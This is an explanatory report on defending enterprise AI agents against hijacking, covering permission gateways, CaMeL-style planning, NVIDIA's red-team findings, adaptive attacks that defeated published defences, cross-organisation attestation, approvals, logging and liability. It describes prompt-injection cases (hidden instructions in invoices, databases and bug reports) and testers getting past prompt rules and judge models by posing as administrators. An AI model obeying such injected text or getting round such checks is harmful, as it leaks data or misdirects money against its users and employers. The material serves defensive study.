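A ban is easiest to enforce on company computers. In June 2026, Microsoft began previewing tools that find and block agents on employees' machines, starting with OpenClaw, according to Mhungu (2026) in *Data Security & AI Report*. A search of laptops won't find cloud agents such as Muse, so the company also has to restrict which apps can connect to its accounts.

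Bans can also backfire. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push employees towards tools with less oversight. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in discouraging bans, but the warning is consistent with the surveys in which many employees admitted breaking their employer's AI rules.

For most jobs, a separate account for the agent is probably the best choice. The travelling employee's agent could have an account that lets it read her work calendar and draft expense claims but not open her work mail. The company could then tell the agent's actions from hers in its logs. For people who run payroll or administer computer systems, a ban makes more sense, because the damage one hijacked agent could do there far outweighs the time it saves.

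### Authority that shrinks when passed on

A hijacker can use an agent's account at any time, even if its permissions are limited. OpenAI therefore recommends giving the agent a separate token for each task that records who requested the work and its purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for one system and one kind of action, so a stolen credential is of little use. But the receiving system has to check the token's purpose as well as its validity, and the agent can still misuse a credential until it expires.

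The task may also pass to other agents. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a scheme in which authority can only shrink along the way. It has three steps:

1. When a person starts a task, the company's systems create a signed record of the permitted resources, actions and kinds of data. The record also contains a declared purpose, limits on things like irreversible actions, and a list of forbidden combinations. An agent might be allowed to read confidential files and to email outsiders, but not to do both in one session.
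2. When one agent passes work to another, the company's systems calculate what the second agent may do. It keeps only the permissions that both its own role and the first agent have, and the forbidden combinations of both apply.
3. Before each action, a gateway outside the model makes six checks and refuses the action if any of them fails.

The gateway checks that:

- the agent has a verified place in the chain
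- the action is within its permissions and limits, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination
- the request belongs to this task, so nobody can replay an old one
- a high-impact action has a valid approval
- the log is available to record it
- the action fits the declared purpose

This would stop the $28,000 car sale if the dealership required a separate permission to approve prices below $31,000. The sales agent doesn't have that permission, so the finance agent couldn't use it on the sales agent's behalf. But this would also block a genuine fleet discount unless an employee with the right authority started the request.

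To test the gateway rather than the model, Muruaga assumed an attacker already controlled the agent and inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one. The tests covered 609 pairings of tasks and attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark and 1,054 cases from another benchmark, InjecAgent.

| Attack | Success without the checks | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out (AgentDojo) | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
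| Deleting or destroying things (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Altering things such as calendar entries (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Stealing data (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm through a single action (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |

The zeros hold only if someone has listed every dangerous combination. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, data theft succeeded 39.9% of the time. The scheme also missed an attack split across two sessions, because it tracks earlier actions only within a session. On ordinary AgentDojo tasks, it cut the completion rate by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person approved some of the blocked actions. Muruaga has published no results from real deployments.

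The direct-harm result matters most for the expense claim. Reading the hotel's message and then filing a claim is what the employee asked for, so the employer can't forbid the combination. The scheme doesn't check whether $480 is the right amount, so the employer still needs the hotel's original invoice to verify it.

### Four failures that NVIDIA's testers kept finding

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, spent six months testing agents. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes four failures that recurred whatever software the agents used.

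| Failure | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internal network could use an agent that held one person's credentials | Let only authorised people use the agent, and give it no more permissions than the person asking | Somebody hijacks an authorised person's own agent |
| The agent's tools could run any code | Avoid command-line tools, or allow a short list of commands in an isolated environment | A permitted command, such as installing a package, runs the attacker's code |
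| The agent could contact any internet address | Block outgoing connections except to a short list | The agent puts the data in a chat reply |
| The agent could read passwords and keys | Keep them in a separate program and issue short-lived tokens | The agent misuses a token it legitimately holds |

Developers most often tried to prevent harm by instructing the model to avoid risky behaviour, and sometimes added a second model to judge the first one's actions. The testers regularly got past both, often just by saying they were administrators or "debugging". After one such claim, an agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its environment.

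Blocking outgoing connections worked better. It forced the testers to work through the agent, which was slow and unreliable, although they still got some credentials out through the chat window. Lists of approved addresses can also go out of date. O'Reilly's *Beyond prompt injection* describes researchers who paid about five dollars to re-register an expired domain that was still on Salesforce's trusted list, then used it to steal customer data.

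Keeping credentials in a separate program has a similar weakness. If the agent can choose the web address for a request, an attacker who hijacks the agent can make the program send them the credential, according to an SC Media article from the security company Sophos. The program should therefore also allow requests only to a fixed address.

According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend refusing every tool call that no rule permits and filtering data by the user's permissions before the model sees it. The filtering prevents an attacker from persuading the agent to reveal records that the user isn't allowed to see.

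The enforcement software also needs protection from the agent. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that even leading governance tools often run in the same process as the agent they control. An attacker who gets the agent to run code might then interfere with the checks, so a company should run the checks in a separate process.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

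- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that could delete files or spend money.

The rule is easy to apply during design. The employer could let one agent read hotel messages with no access to company systems, and let another file claims using only data the employee has entered, though this means more work for her. Muse, which Meta launched nearly a year after publishing the rule, has all three properties and asks for approval only before some actions.

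Meta's diagram labels any combination of two properties "safe", which is too generous because an agent can make an expensive booking without private data. The limit to one session is also a weakness, because an agent can save a stranger's text in one session and treat it as its user's wish in a later one.

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the memory problem by labelling each stored statement with its source and permitted uses. The agent can report that a web page calls a supplier "approved", but can't treat this as its user's approval. With GPT-5.6-terra, the method cut the success rate of memory attacks from 26.7% to 2.6%, and the agent still recalled 86.3% of what users had asked it to remember. A stricter method blocked about as many attacks, but the agent recalled only 9.6%.

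### CaMeL: planning without reading the untrusted text

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) lets an agent use untrusted text without letting that text determine its actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design's three parts. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from the untrusted material. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may see it.

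Suppose the employee asks her agent to claim her hotel bill. The planner writes a program that finds the invoice, has the second model extract the amount, and files a claim. Because the planner never reads the invoice, an instruction hidden there can't add a step that forwards her mail, but it can still change the amount from $180 to $480. The labels let the software require approval for any amount taken from an outside email.

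The planner has to prepare for every case before it sees the data. If the employee asks her agent to "deal with whatever the hotel needs", the planner can't work out the steps without knowing what the hotel wants.

The protection can also disappear when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the details to an outsider. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

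The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request one agent sends another into an instruction and a separate package of data. The receiving planner sees only the instruction, and the software rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

| Set-up | Average attack success rate, five models |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

These averages are a poor guide to the strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test without any CaMeL, and most of the 12.9% came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a separate set of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two.

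Multi-CaMeL also assumes a hierarchy in which each agent takes instructions from one parent. A buyer's assistant and a dealership's agent have no common parent, and neither has reason to trust the other's labels. Each can still use CaMeL by treating everything the other sends as data. That would keep the dealership from adding steps to the assistant's plan, but the assistant might still accept a false claim about the warranty.

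### Whether such designs are in production

In spring 2026, Sophos wrote that no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent, had adopted CaMeL. This assessment became slightly out of date on 20 May, when Microsoft added a related design, FIDES, to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains how FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. Once the agent has read something untrusted, the software blocks any tool that doesn't accept untrusted input. In Microsoft's example, a public bug report contains instructions for an agent to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. The agent can read the file, but the software then blocks it from posting anything because private data is in use. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted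 text from the main model and has a second model summarise it.

Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature and listed several limitations. If a developer forgets to label a source, the software treats its content as trusted and public, which is the more dangerous default. A single untrusted message can also restrict the agent for the rest of its run. Mhungu's July 2026 survey of Microsoft's security products still listed this kind of control as experimental research.

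Developers can therefore build on such a design now, but a company shouldn't assume that the agents it buys use one. It can ask the supplier whether software outside the model tracks untrusted text and what that software blocks.

### How defences fare against attackers who adapt

Many published defences looked strong because their developers tested them on a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 of them, adapting the attacks to each defence. Human testers got past all 12, according to SC Media.

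Two of the defences relied on how developers present text to the model. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The AgentDojo benchmark's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks found by automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

Later tests had similar results. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacking model that learned from the defender's replies over hundreds of rounds. The attacking model made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, and every defence that relied on the defending model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked replies before the user saw them. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of filter suits passwords, which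 have an exact form to look for, but it would do less to stop an agent from hinting at a medical condition.

Training a model to ignore injected instructions helps but is not enough. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), attacks that reframed a malicious request succeeded 32.5% of the time against SecAlign, which uses this kind of training. They never succeeded against a simplified version of CaMeL, in which the model that read the web page had no access to the secret.

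Current models are much harder to hijack than those early results suggest. Muruaga reports that attacks in the large public competition described earlier succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. Those rates still favour an attacker who can try hundreds of times.

The case for controls outside the model is strong, though attackers have tested them less. Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks on the *Bounded Agents* scheme, and multi-CaMeL's perfect score comes from a benchmark of existing attacks. The guarantees of these controls also assume that the surrounding software has no flaws, and the current CaMeL software can fail to track some untrusted influences. A company should use the most resistant model it can afford and still limit the damage if that model follows an attacker's instructions.

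### Identity and evidence between organisations

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose a way for organisations to check one another's agents without a central authority. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners. When an agent sends a request, the receiving organisation goes through five layers:

- **Identity:** did the agent sign the request with its own key?
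- **Trust:** did a recognised organisation issue its certificate, and is the certificate still valid?
- **Attestation:** is the agent running the model, tools and standing instructions that its owner approved?
- **Policy:** may this request do what it asks? In the test system, outsiders could read another organisation's records but not change them.
- **Accountability:** the system records each permitted action in a signed log.

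Attestation is the most unusual part. An agent can keep its certificate after someone replaces its model or rewrites its instructions, so an identity check alone would not detect the change.

The researchers simulated eight organisations in a single program. They ran 14 kinds of attack, using two of those organisations and five fairly old or small models. The share of attacks the system stopped rose from 43% to 84% overall, and from 40% to 80% for the 11 attacks they ran at every stage.

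| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Secretly replaced model | 0% | 100% |
| Order from another organisation to change records | 15% | 71% |
| Compromised agent inside the organisation | 44% | 67% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% |

Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise, so the improvement for compromised agents may not be real. The system completed ordinary tasks as often as before, and the checks took less than a thousandth of a second.

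ATI did nothing about prompt injection, which many of the attacks in earlier sections use. The attestation results also come from comparisons inside one program. The researchers have released a package in which a calling agent sends a signed report about itself, but they didn't test it in their experiments. The report comes from the computer that runs the agent, so an attacker who controls that computer could falsify the report.

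Adoption is a bigger obstacle. Each organisation would have to issue certificates, maintain a list of approved set-ups, run a checking program in front of its agents, and tell partners about revoked certificates. Without a central authority, 100 organisations that all deal with one another would need 4,950 key exchanges.

For personal agents, Meta and OpenAI would have to take part in attestation, because their customers can't attest to a model that runs in the provider's cloud. The certificates would then tell the dealership that Muse was running a set-up Meta had approved, but not whether that set-up was safe. Companies such as Amazon, which complained that Muse doesn't identify itself, would welcome the certificates. Meta may be less keen, because shops could also use them to block Muse.

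### When human approval helps

Asking a person for approval works best when the request is rare, the harm would be serious, and the person can check the facts without relying on the agent. A change to a supplier's bank details meets all three conditions if the employee calls the supplier on a number already on file. The call takes a few minutes, and a hijacked agent can't fake it by controlling the employee's screen.

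Asking the user for approval works badly for routine actions. If an agent asks 30 times each working day and one request a year is malicious, its user sees about 7,500 requests for every one she should refuse. After a few weeks she will probably approve most of them without reading them.

The obvious answer is to ask for approval less often. Under the AWS and SANS guidance, every high-impact action needs a person's approval, however confident the model is, but low-impact actions can proceed when confidence is high. Labels that track untrusted text could reduce the number of requests further. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests asking only when it matters, such as when an action would reveal information to someone who doesn't already have it.

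OpenAI recommends that the approval message show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. An employee who is asked "Allow access to the expense system?" learns almost nothing about what she is approving. If the message reads "Claim $480 from your employer, using an amount from an email the hotel sent today", she may remember that the room cost $180. Ordinary software should write the message from the actual request, because a hijacked agent could describe the request misleadingly.

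An approval should cover only the action the person saw. In Muruaga's scheme, each approval works once, expires, and applies to the exact details of one request, so an agent can't get approval for $180 and then claim $480.

### Records that both sides need

If the false claim got through and the employer noticed it a month later, investigators would need records from several organisations to reconstruct what happened.

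| Record | Who holds it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel's message, and which agent or person wrote it | The hotel | Whether the hotel's own system produced the message |
| What the employee's agent read and did before filing the claim | The agent's provider | Which message led to the claim |
| The claim, the credential used and any approval | The employer | Who appeared to be asking, and which checks the claim passed |
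| What the expense agent considered and decided | The employer | Why it paid |
| The payment | The employer's bank | How much money left, and where it went |

OpenAI's minimum list for a company's own logs is similar, covering the person who started the work, the agent, the task, the relevant context and rules, the action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. A task number that travels with the request would let investigators link the records. Without one, they have to match them by time and wording, which is harder when agents rephrase what they pass on, as in Microsoft's questionnaire attack.

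Full records would contain a lot of private mail. ATI's log keeps a hash of each action's details, a short value calculated from them. Anyone with the original text can confirm that it matches the hash, but nobody can read the text from the hash. If the provider kept a hash of each message its agent read, the hotel's copy could confirm which message the agent saw, though the hash would be useless if nobody had kept the original.

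ATI and *Bounded Agents* both include the hash of the previous entry in each new log entry. Changing or removing an earlier entry breaks the chain, but deleting the most recent entries does not. An organisation can make such deletions detectable by regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider.

To get the provider's records, the employer could register a personal agent only if the employee promises to request the relevant entries after an incident. The employer could also choose providers that keep those entries long enough.

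The AWS and SANS guidance recommends collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the alerts, because systems built to monitor people misclassify what agents do. During that time, the riskiest agents run without tuned alerts, and an attack already under way could be counted as normal behaviour. The company can still set simple alerts from the first day, for example for new bank details or the first message to an unfamiliar address.

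### Cutting off one agent without locking out its user

If an agent signs in with its user's password, the company may have to change the password and end all the user's sessions to remove the agent. If the agent has its own account, the company can disable that account while the user keeps working.

OpenAI distinguishes between stopping an agent and revoking its authority, and a company needs to do both. An agent that has stopped may have left a valid token with another service, while one that has lost its token may still be finishing a job. For the employee's agent, responders could work in this order:

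1. Pause the agent's running tasks, and ask the employee to pause it on the provider's side.
2. Cancel its access to the work mailbox and the expense system, along with any tokens it obtained from them.
3. Find the tasks it passed to other agents and stop those too.
4. Reverse payments and changes where possible.
5. Check its stored memories and instructions before letting it back in, since a worm or false "permission" may still be there.

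The employer controls only some of this, because it cannot reach her private mailbox or the provider's stored copies. ATI includes revocation for single agents, but its experiments tested only the removal of a whole partner organisation. Removing a hotel group or Meta would be drastic, because it would cut off every customer to stop one agent.

A company should rehearse the procedure and measure how long each step takes. The agent's credentials shouldn't give it access to backups.

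### Who answers for the harm

No general law yet settles who pays when one organisation's agent harms another organisation without a human ordering it to. Existing law covers parts of the question, and it mostly places responsibility on the people and companies that build or use the agent.

California has the most direct rule. Since January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the claim, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or partly somebody else's fault. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a company that then sued in California, the main question would probably have been whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

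A Canadian tribunal reached a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a bereavement discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and made the airline pay. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but they would probably reject the same argument from a dealership whose agent invents a warranty.

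The buyer may also be bound by what her agent does. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The act lets an individual undo some mistakes she makes when dealing with a company's automated system, but it's unclear whether that covers a purchase by an assistant that somebody else manipulated.

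New European Union product liability rules will treat software as a product, so its maker can be liable for defects even if it wasn't careless. The rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data, so the rules wouldn't help an employer recover a false $500 payment.

OpenAI's guide tells companies that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. This is a supplier's view of its customers' duties, not a statement of law. The rule also fits personal agents poorly, because the employee chose the agent, the provider controls the model and the employer let the agent into the expense system. *Amazon v. Perplexity* doesn't settle responsibility either, because the appeals court didn't consider who pays when an agent does damage.

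In the hotel case, the employer could try to recover the money from whoever received it, or from the hotel if the hotel's agent wrote the malicious message. The employer would need the provider's records to prove that the agent wrote it. Suing the employee would be unattractive, and probably difficult if the employer had approved her agent. An employer should therefore decide in advance who bears such losses, write this into its agent policy and supplier contracts, and limit automatic payments to an amount it can afford to lose.
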